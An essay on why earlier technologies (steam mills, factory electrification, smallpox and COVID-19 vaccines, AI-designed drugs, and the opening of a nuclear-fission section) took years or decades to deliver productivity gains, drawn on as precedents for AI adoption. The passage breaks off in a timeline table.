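Existing equipment also slowed the spread of steam. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) measured this delay in the United States. They digitised the surviving census records of lumber and flour mills for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880, about 80,000 observations in 689 counties, and linked the records of individual mills over time.

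New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered mills were to switch to it. Over the period, the share choosing steam rose from 29 to about 47 percent among new mills and from 8 to about 12 percent among existing water mills. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching cost a mill about two months' revenue. Roughly nine tenths of this was money already spent on water works, which were attached to the mill and hard to sell.

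Although only 2 percent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, the problem persisted because many of the new mills also chose water. Steam made each extra unit of output about 9 percent cheaper, but the fixed costs of running a steam mill were three times as high, so steam suited large mills better than small ones. A small mill that started with a water wheel and later grew would have to abandon its own expensive water works to switch to steam. Hornbeck and colleagues call this "recurring lock-in".

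In simulations, steam reached 30 percent of mills in 1854 if water mills could switch to steam at no cost, and in 1877 if they could never switch. The actual date was roughly halfway between, so lock-in to water power delayed steam by something like a decade at that stage.

The size of this estimate depends on the model and on the assumption that counties with weak rivers would otherwise have developed like other counties. Mills were also an easy case because steam drove the same machinery as water had, so their owners did not need the new layouts that electricity later required.

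In the simulations, lock-in also depends on a new technology's fixed costs. With the same switching costs, a technology with high fixed costs took 16 years to come close to its final share of users, while one with low fixed costs got there within a year. Hornbeck and colleagues list large language models among the recent technologies that small firms can adopt with little fixed investment.

### Missing knowledge and existing equipment

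Steam took so long to raise productivity mostly because, for more than a century after Newcomen's engine, engineers did not know how to build a high-pressure engine that was safe, reliable and cheap enough for an ordinary mill. Existing water wheels and low-pressure engines then delayed adoption of the better engines by years or decades, but this cannot explain why steam power cost a Manchester mill as much in 1830 as in 1800.

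More research could have shortened the wait for knowledge far more than the wait for old equipment to wear out. The Cornish engineers improved their engines quickly once they compared results, and they could have started earlier. A correct theory of heat in Watt's time would have pointed engineers towards high pressure decades sooner. But they would still have needed boilers that did not burst, and some faults appeared only after an engine had run day and night for months. Even with shared data, Cornwall's rapid improvement took from 1811 to about 1846.

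Research could not have done as much to replace water wheels that already worked, because their owners had little reason to switch until steam became much cheaper. A cheaper small engine would have helped mainly by giving people who were building new mills a reason to choose steam over a water wheel.

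## Electricity: why factories took forty years to benefit

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories were probably using it to run machines a year later. Yet American manufacturing productivity grew slowly for decades before it surged in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had not yet raised productivity. David argued that factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and that the large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on this history when they compare AI to electricity.

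### From line shafts to single motors

In most steam-powered factories, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks of this system in *From Shafts to Wires*. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant workers had to carry materials back and forth.

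At first, factory owners changed as little as possible. They replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This made sense for a large mill mainly if the wires brought in cheap water power from a distance, because big steam engines still cost less to run than motors on purchased electricity.

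In the 1890s some owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. This "group drive" let one department stop its machines while the others kept working, and it typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

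"Unit drive" put a separate motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose 20 or 30 percent with the same workers, machines and floor space. Those manufacturers were enthusiasts reporting to technical societies, so their results were probably better than average.

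David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe new single-storey factories that could be lightly built because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Materials moved in a line from one machine to the next, and a change in one department did not require shutting down the rest.

### Slow adoption or slow benefits?

The table shows Devine's figures for American manufacturing, except the electric share for 1889, which comes from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

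| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Homes adopted electricity no faster than factories did. About 3 percent had electric light around 1900, and the share passed 50 percent only in the 1920s, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis 2023), which takes the figures from David's article.

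A rise from 5 to 78 percent in thirty years implies a growth rate of about 0.14 a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. At that rate, factories would take about 31 years to go from 10 to 90 percent electric power, so diffusion accounts for most of the forty years.

According to David and Wright, output per combined unit of labour and capital ("total factor productivity") in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so most industries must have shared the cause.

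The surge came just after electricity had passed the halfway mark, which is when simple arithmetic would put it. Suppose a product costs 1 to make in an old factory and 1 − g in an electric one, and electric factories make a share Y of all output. The average cost is then 1 − gY, and productivity grows at the rate

gY′ / (1 − gY)

where Y′ is the yearly increase in Y. On a logistic curve, Y′ is largest when Y is 50 percent. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity grows fastest slightly later. If electric factories cost 30 percent less to run, the peak comes when they make about 54 percent of output.

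In this calculation every factory benefits as soon as it adopts electricity, yet the national surge still comes decades after the first motor. The timing of the 1920s surge therefore can't show whether most factories adopted electricity late, or adopted it earlier but waited years for their gains while they reorganised.

### Why owners waited

David's main explanation is that old factories still worked, so owners had little reason to replace them. Lancashire's mill owners had kept their low-pressure steam engines for much the same reason. One shoe factory in Maine kept using a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962. David and Wright add that the strong investment climate of the 1920s gave many firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive.

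Electricity was also expensive for a long time. Its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, according to David. It then fell by 6.8 percent a year for a decade, and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, electricity in 1920 cost about a fifth of what it had in 1902. Much of the fall came from steam turbines, which drove large generators more cheaply than piston engines could, and from longer transmission lines. Until then, many factories had to generate their own power. In 1909, factories generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity on site. By 1919, that share had fallen to 43 percent, and they bought the power for the rest.

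Regulation held back these cheaper supplies. David and Wright say that prices fell substantially only after regulation of utilities had largely moved from town governments to the states. Holding companies could then raise money for regional networks.

Few people knew how to design an electric factory. David stressed that architects and electrical engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places before enough of them had experience. Manufacturers also had to redesign the machines. In 1901 most machine tools were still built to be driven by belts, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the tool as only a "trend". The cheap alternating-current motor, on sale from 1892, ran at a nearly fixed speed, so it suited many workshops only after they had switched to more specialised machines.

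### Tests with local and factory data

Later economists have tested David's account by comparing places and factories that got cheap electricity at different times. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas of the United States between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric station had cheaper power. Industries that had used a lot of power per unit of output in 1890 stood to gain most from it. The researchers combined these two facts:

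effect of cheap electricity = (productivity lead of power-hungry industries near hydropower) − (their lead elsewhere)

Here "near" means within 70 kilometres. By 1900, labour productivity had grown about 4 percent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th. This extra gain reached about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. The same comparison shows no difference before electricity arrived.

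When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, the gains became visible only in 1930. They conclude that gains took so long to appear in national figures mainly because electricity was expensive or unavailable, and much less because factories needed to reorganise. Factories with access to hydropower reorganised quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a wider range of occupations.

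A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, fits this account. The riverbank was too steep for the mill to use water power directly, so its owners needed another way to bring the power across a canal. In 1893 they accepted General Electric's bid for seventeen ceiling-mounted motors, although it was the most expensive. The motors were several times more powerful than any the company had built of that type, yet the mill was running on them by 1894.

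The evidence for large gains by 1900 is weaker than the evidence for 1920. The main measure of access comes from a map of power stations in 1912, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues used a list of stations that did exist in 1900, the results were much noisier but still showed gains by 1920. Their estimates also imply that 1 percent more electric power per unit of output raised labour productivity by 1.5 percent. That effect seems too large for an input that cost so little, and hydropower may have helped these industries in other ways.

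Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Electrified mills had 12 percent higher total factor productivity than the others, but this may be partly because well-managed mills electrified sooner. Damron therefore compared each mill before and after it adopted electricity, allowing for changes that affected all mills. Adoption raised output per worker by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent.

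Mills that ran entirely on electricity did better than those that combined it with steam or water. The fully electric mills installed more spindles per worker, but this explained little of the gain, and they did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron concludes that the gain came from rearranging the machines, but infers this by elimination because the records do not describe any mill's layout.

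The same data support several of the proposed causes of delay. Water-powered mills, which had costly water works to abandon, were less likely to electrify than steam-powered mills. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Corporations adopted electricity more often than partnerships and individual owners did, mostly because they had more capital.

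On balance, these studies suggest that the delay before about 1914 was mainly because electricity was expensive or unavailable. Old equipment and the need to reorganise factories probably mattered more afterwards, when electricity was getting cheaper every year but many owners still kept their drive shafts.

### How much of the 1920s surge was electricity?

Damron cites growth-accounting estimates that electricity accounted for a quarter to a half of manufacturing productivity growth from 1919 to 1929. Productivity rose about 76 percent over the decade on the older estimates that David and Wright use, so electricity alone would have raised it by roughly 15 to 33 percent.

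Damron's own result is hard to reconcile with this. The electric share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If electricity made a factory 9 percent more productive, that shift would raise average productivity by only about 2 percent. Both findings could be right if most of the gain came from new factories, or from electrified factories that replaced group drive with unit drive, since Damron's before-and-after comparison would largely miss both. Otherwise, the growth-accounting studies probably credit electricity with gains that had other causes.

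Other changes may also have raised factory productivity in the 1920s. Immigration from Europe averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut it off. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labour led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, just as electric plants were making reliable workers more valuable. Henry Ford's assembly methods also spread in the 1920s. They worked better with electric motors, but factory owners might have adopted them for other reasons.

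In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) recalculated productivity for 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941. They found that productivity grew more slowly than older estimates had suggested, and that the growth was spread widely across industries. In the working-paper version, they reject the claim that four "great inventions", including electricity, caused most of this growth.

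### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay could also be measurement error. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) points out that firms adopting a new technology also invest in complementary changes, such as new processes, products and skills. National accounts count the hours people spend on this work but largely miss the value of what they create, so measured productivity growth is too low at first. It is too high later, when the investments pay off, because the accounts include the extra output but not the earlier investments that help produce it.

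Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them work on a new layout instead. In the third year everyone returns to production, and the layout raises total output to 110. The factory gave up 20 units of output to develop the layout, and using it costs 3 units a year in interest and wear.

| Year | Goods made | Measured productivity | Output including the new layout | Inputs including the new layout | Adjusted productivity |
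|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 103 | 107 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent. Adjusted productivity stays level for two years and then rises by about 7 percent. The J-curve is named for the path of the measured figures, which fall and then rise past their starting point.

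Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity, adjusted for computer hardware and software, was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, which implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. They also found in that paper that the effects of AI were small but growing.

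The J-curve probably explains little of the delay with electricity. Output per hour in American factories rose in every decade before 1919, so there is no dip in the figures. In 1899, when electricity supplied less than 5 percent of factory power, redesigning factories for it can't have taken up much of manufacturing's labour. The effect may have been larger between 1909 and 1919. But a J-curve begins only once firms start to invest, and most factory owners had not yet started.

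### One precedent among several

Electrification has become the standard precedent for AI partly because David's argument looked right when American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. David made the argument more cautiously than many who cite it. The 2000 article warns that nothing about the path of a new technology is fixed in advance, because it depends on business decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet.

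In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (June 2026), the economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good precedent but gives equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies to drive it, and the boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. These episodes suggest that growth can surge for other reasons and that the gains from a major technology may not last, so electricity's pattern of a long wait followed by a large reward may not hold for other technologies.

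### A technology that can plan the reorganisation

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system might plan the changes a firm needs to make to use AI. Whether this would shorten the delay depends on how much of it comes from a lack of plans.

Detroit Edison tried something similar with human engineers in 1905, when it offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Devine reports that utilities found it easier to sell such services to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own power, since few owners would write off working equipment. Free planning evidently helped, but it did not make old equipment worth replacing.

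A much better factory design might have led owners to replace their old factories sooner. Suppose an old factory costs 50 a year to run, and a new one would cost 42 a year to run plus 10 a year in interest and wear. Rebuilding would save 8 and cost 10, so the owner waits. If a better design cut the new factory's running costs to 38, the owner would save 12 and rebuild at once. Planning that only copies what experienced engineers already know would mostly help people who are building anyway, while planning that finds much better designs could also lead owners to rebuild earlier.

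AI could probably have shortened the search for good factory layouts and machine tools by many years. It might also have designed better turbines sooner, but crews would still have had to build the power stations and lines. An office adopting AI usually has less heavy equipment to replace than a cotton mill switching to electricity did. But it still has staff, contracts and older software that suit its present way of working, and someone has to agree to change them.

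To test this directly, researchers could give one group of firms an AI system for their existing tasks, and give another group the same system with a detailed AI-written plan for reorganising and help carrying it out. If the second group gained much sooner, a lack of planning would explain an important part of the delay. If both groups lagged equally far behind new firms built around AI, existing equipment and commitments would be the more likely obstacle. Records of when each firm adopted the technology and when it reorganised would also help.

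## Vaccination: fast design, slow testing and delivery

Vaccination needed far less reorganisation than electric power did, because one successful dose protected a person within about two weeks. Yet 184 years passed between Edward Jenner's first vaccination in 1796 and the World Health Organization's declaration in 1980 that smallpox had been eradicated. In 2020, regulators authorised a COVID-19 vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

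### From arm to arm

On 14 May 1796, Jenner, an English country doctor, infected a boy named James Phipps with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. When Jenner later exposed Phipps to smallpox, the boy did not fall ill. Jenner published the method in 1798, and *Technological resources during the early dissemination of the smallpox vaccine* reports that it spread to the major European cities in 1799 and 1800. By comparison, printing had taken about 26 years to reach the average city that adopted it before 1500.

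Doctors needed little equipment besides a lancet, but they did need a supply of live cowpox. They took fluid from a blister on a recently vaccinated person and scratched it into the next person's arm. According to *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States*, doctors relied on this arm-to-arm method for 80 to 90 years. They could also dry the fluid on threads or between glass plates to transport it, but it often lost its strength on the way. If a chain of vaccinations broke, doctors had to fetch new material from another town or find an infected animal. Arm-to-arm vaccination also sometimes passed on syphilis.

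In November 1803, the Spanish surgeon Francisco Javier de Balmis sailed with 22 orphan boys to carry the vaccine across the Atlantic. The expedition's doctors vaccinated two boys at a time and passed the cowpox to the next pair nine or ten days later, so 22 boys could keep it alive for about 100 days. The expedition also used three enslaved girls from Cuba as carriers. By the time Balmis returned in 1806, it had vaccinated hundreds of thousands of people in Spanish America, the Philippines and China. When Balmis reached Puerto Rico, doctors there already had vaccine from a nearby Danish island. *The Smallpox Vaccine in Latin America* describes how colonial officials and doctors had been asking for supplies.

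Governments soon began to require vaccination. Bavaria did so in 1807, Denmark in 1810 and Sweden in 1816. *Jenner's Legacy* recounts that Britain started with free vaccine in 1840 and in the same year banned variolation, the older and riskier practice of infecting people with smallpox itself. Parliament made vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. Stricter enforcement after 1867 brought repeated fines and organised resistance, and tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Leicester in 1885. Many objected on grounds of liberty or religion, but others feared syphilis, which arm-to-arm vaccination could transmit. In 1898 Parliament allowed conscientious objectors to opt out and replaced arm-to-arm vaccination with vaccine grown on calves.

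Leicester developed another way to control smallpox. From 1877, the town combined prompt reporting of cases with isolation and quarantine (Sharma, Sharma and Singh, 2024, in *Etymologia*). The World Health Organization (WHO) used a similar approach, together with vaccination, in the last years of the smallpox eradication campaign.

### Why eradication took until 1980

Heat was one reason smallpox survived in the tropics long after it had become rare in Europe. Until the 1960s most smallpox vaccine was a liquid that heat could ruin within a few days, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London developed a practical way to freeze-dry it. The dried vaccine lasted more than a month at 37°C.

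Many laboratories were slow to adopt the method or made the vaccine badly. Donald Henderson, who led WHO's later campaign, said in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. WHO arranged independent testing, and consultants wrote a production manual and helped laboratories in poorer countries. All the vaccine met the standard by 1973, roughly twenty years after Collier's work.

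WHO had adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, after a Soviet proposal. Each country was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of its people. Simple theory gives a similar target. If one case would infect R other people in a population without immunity, the disease stops spreading once the immune share exceeds

1 − 1/R

For smallpox, R was probably around 5, so vaccinating 80 percent of people would stop transmission if the vaccine worked and immune people were spread evenly. In practice, much of the vaccine was weak, and campaigns often missed the same poor or remote communities.

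According to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Intensifies Its Campaign to Eradicate Smallpox*, smallpox was endemic in 59 countries and territories at the time of the Soviet proposal and in 31 by 1966. Nearly half of the affected places had therefore stopped the disease before WHO launched its intensified programme in January 1967, which is where many histories begin.

The intensified programme added surveillance and "ring vaccination". Health workers searched for cases, isolated each patient and vaccinated the people around them. *Smallpox* describes how guards watched patients' homes day and night while teams mapped every house within five kilometres and vaccinated the residents. The disease suited this method because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and it spread slowly enough for teams to contain outbreaks. In western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries were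 free of smallpox within two years.

The teams also had a better tool, the bifurcated needle, which held a drop of vaccine between two prongs. *Smallpox Eradication*, a review of the African campaign, reports that almost anyone could learn to use the needle in a few minutes, that it saved a lot of vaccine, and that more than 95 percent of vaccinations succeeded.

Governments reported about 132,000 smallpox cases in 1967, according to *Smallpox and its eradication* (Fenner, 1988), but the true number was far higher. *Present State of Global Smallpox Eradication* (Shafa, 1973) put it at 2.5 million, falling to 200,000 six years later. A 1977 article, *Smallpox eradication*, raised the estimate for 1967 to between 10 and 15 million, which would mean that governments had reported only about one case in a hundred. By December 1976, health workers knew of just two active cases. The last natural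 case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared eradication on 8 May 1980 after more than two years of checks.

Better vaccine technology could have brought that date forward, since Henderson considered a reliable, heat-stable vaccine even more important than surveillance. But the programme also needed people and money. At one point 150,000 workers were going from village to village in the Indian subcontinent. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that WHO seldom spent more than $2.4 million a year (in constant dollars) from its regular budget on eradication, and could not raise the few million more it needed.

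### The COVID-19 timetable in days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days to design. It consists of tiny droplets of fat containing messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells make the spike protein found on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Once scientists had the virus's genome, they could write the instructions on a computer.

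| Event | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle on a sequence | 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 7 February | 27 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| Moderna's trial of 30,000 people begins | 27 July | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announce efficacy results | 9 November | 303 |
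| Moderna announces efficacy results | 16 November | 310 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December | 326 |
| The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

Britain was the first country to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine after a large trial had reported efficacy results. Russia had authorised one in August, before its large trial began.

Design took 2 of Moderna's 342 days (p = 0.006), so by Amdahl's law, instantaneous design would have made the whole process only 1.006 times faster. Even if everything before the first human dose had taken no time, 277 days would have remained, a speed-up of 1.2 times.

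Overlapping the trials saved much more. Drug developers normally test a product in three phases: a small trial mainly for safety, a medium-sized one for dose and early signs of benefit, and a large one to show that it works. Moderna's first two trials were each due to follow volunteers for about 13 months. If each phase had begun only after the previous one finished, the large trial would have started about 26 months after the first dose. It started after four and a half months, so the overlap saved up to 22 months. The saving over ordinary practice is smaller, because companies often start the next phase based on early results. However, they may also pause between phases to raise money or consult regulators.

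Manufacturing in advance also saved several months. Moderna signed its main production agreement, with the Swiss company Lonza, on 1 May 2020, 231 days before American authorisation. If it had waited for authorisation, large deliveries might have come more than seven months later. Companies rarely manufacture before approval because they lose the investment if the product fails. In 2020, governments covered much of that risk by paying for development and ordering doses in advance.

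The length of the large trial depended on how fast participants caught the virus. If a trial has n people in each group, a share λ of the unvaccinated group falls ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a share e of cases, then the expected number of cases a month is

nλ(2 − e)

Moderna's trial had about 15,000 people in each group, and its first analysis found 94.5 percent efficacy from 95 cases. If 0.3 percent of the unvaccinated group fell ill each month, the trial would record about 47 cases a month and reach 95 in two months. At a tenth of that infection rate, it would take 20 months. Doubling the number of participants would halve the wait, but adding participants wouldn't shorten a trial that tests whether a drug slows lung damage over a year.

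Delivery was much faster in rich countries than in poor ones. Britain gave its first dose outside a trial six days after authorisation. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about half in lower-middle-income countries and less than a tenth in low-income countries. A year later, the share in low-income countries was still about a quarter. Rich governments had bought most of the early supply, and some producing countries restricted exports. Later, when doses were more plentiful, weak demand and shortages of health workers and refrigeration also slowed vaccination.

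### The decades before the two-day design

The two-day design depended on about thirty years of earlier research. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks kept it from setting off a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers developed the fat droplets that protect mRNA. Work on MERS, a related coronavirus, led to a 2017 paper on how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna used that method in January 2020.

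Amdahl's law gives a very different result if we count from 1990. Research then takes up 30 of about 31 years, so making it ten times faster would cut the total to about four years, a speed-up of nearly eight times. But much of that research consisted of animal experiments, early human trials and waits for funding. If only half of the 30 years could have gone ten times faster, the total would have been about 17 years, a speed-up of 1.8 times. AI could have saved little time on the design of this particular vaccine, but it might greatly shorten the search for the next method of making vaccines.

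### AI-designed medicines in human trials

No drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The tracker lists the FDA's typical trial lengths as several months for Phase 1, several months to two years for Phase 2, and one to four years for Phase 3. With a standard review of 10 to 12 months, the total is roughly three to eight years, not counting gaps between phases.

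| Candidate | What AI contributed | Stage in late 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | helped select the molecule | FDA review | decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | improved the antibody | Phase 3 | results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | results around October 2029 |
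| Cambridge coronavirus vaccine | designed the active ingredient | Phase 1 complete | Phase 2 planned |
| Isomorphic Labs' candidates | designs the molecules | not yet in humans | first trials |

The drug rentosertib is the clearest test of AI design, because AI chose both the target protein and the molecule. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that the company Insilico Medicine went from a target to a candidate ready for safety testing in 18 months, a step that usually takes three to four years. Insilico named the candidate in February 2021, but the first Phase 3 patient did not receive a dose until September 2026. The trial's lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

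The whole process would then take ten to eleven years, including the one and a half that AI-assisted design took. AI saved about two years at the start, and making the design stage instantaneous would speed up the whole process by less than a fifth.

Some of the remaining time is not biologically necessary. The Phase 3 trial will treat each patient for 52 weeks, but its results are due about three years after the first dose. Most of the other two years will probably be spent recruiting 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, about seven per hospital. Better recruitment could shorten that wait. The trial is still needed because the evidence so far is limited. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on a placebo.

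Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug as designed with AI, but the research president of Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Nimbus combined physics-based simulations with machine learning. Takeda, which now owns the drug, reports that about 70 percent of patients taking it in two large trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 and 13 percent on a placebo. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this successful drug will have spent about seven years in development before the FDA's decision.

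The AI-designed vaccine has produced weaker results. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used machine learning to design an ingredient meant to protect against a whole family of coronaviruses. Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026) reports that the trial ran from late 2021 to 2023 and that its results came out in June 2026. The vaccine appeared safe in 39 volunteers, but Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials* reports that it raised antibody levels only slightly. Most of the volunteers had earlier vaccinations and infections, which would have made any effect harder to see.

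Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company spun out of Google DeepMind in 2021, had not dosed anyone by August 2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding that November, it was still preparing its first drug candidates for trials.

AI-designed drugs may fail less often, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (City News Service, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the industry average, but their 40 percent success rate in Phase 2 was no better than usual. *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (PYMNTS) gives a Phase 2 success rate of 45 percent for companies built around AI, against 29 percent for the industry. The two comparisons use different baselines and few drugs.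 There have also been clear failures. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

### Proposals for shorter trials

Administrative work takes up some of the time before and during trials. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an American government plan that attributes delays to unclear rules, repeated ethics reviews and outdated systems for enrolling patients. It also cites a finding that almost half of the changes companies made to trial plans were avoidable. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot scheme in which research institutions help companies prepare first trials and the agency reviews each part of an application as it arrives. BioSpace's *HHS debuts 'unprecedented' initiative to 'restore American leadership' in clinical trials* reports that the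 government hopes to cut early trial timelines by up to a year. The scheme will start with only eight to ten projects, so evidence of its effect will take time.

The FDA can also review results faster. Under a voucher programme that began in 2025, it aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs it considers national priorities. Seven drugs had won approval this way by June 2026. Fast reviews are useful only if companies and patients trust the decisions, and patient, industry and trade groups called for a pause because of secretive drug selection and interference by senior officials.

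In February 2026 the FDA moved from normally requiring two large trials to accepting one with supporting evidence. The change risks approving more useless drugs. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent (1 in 40) chance of appearing to work in one trial, its chance of passing two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600. Supporting evidence can reduce some of the added risk. The change may also save little time, because companies often run both trials at once, as Takeda did with zasocitinib. Dropping one would mainly save money and free patients for other studies.

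Vaccine developers could save time with "challenge trials", in which they deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for people to catch a disease. Some people urged this for COVID-19 in 2020, but Britain began the first such study only in March 2021. For Moderna's vaccine, a challenge trial could have saved at most the 112 days between the start of the large trial and its first results, minus the time needed to prepare a suitable dose of virus. Critics objected that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that results in healthy young adults might not apply to older people. A small trial is also likely to miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people has a 78 percent chance of including at least one case, while a trial with 100 has a 1 percent chance.

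AI companies propose to simulate trials before running them. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that one start-up, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several closely watched trials in advance and got five of six right. It correctly predicted that a muscular dystrophy drug would fail, but wrongly predicted that a heart drug would succeed. Tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11 percent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The chemist Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate, told a conference in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

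Good simulations could still increase the number of new drugs long before regulators accepted simulations in place of human trials. Only about 12 percent of drug candidates win approval, so companies test about eight for each success. If simulations helped companies drop enough bad candidates before trials to raise that share to 24 percent, the same number of trials would yield twice as many new drugs, though each would take as long to test.

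## Nuclear energy: a bomb in under seven years, then stalled power stations

The United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. It began building enormous plants to make material for the bomb in 1943, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, much as governments in 2020 paid for vaccine factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Nuclear power stations, which use the same reaction to make electricity, spread for about four decades and then stalled.

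### From fission to the first test

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that uranium nuclei had split. Each split releases energy and two or three neutrons. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus.

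| Event | Date | Time after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | December 1938 | 0 |
| Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that a bomb would need pounds of uranium-235, not tons | March 1940 | 1 year 3 months |
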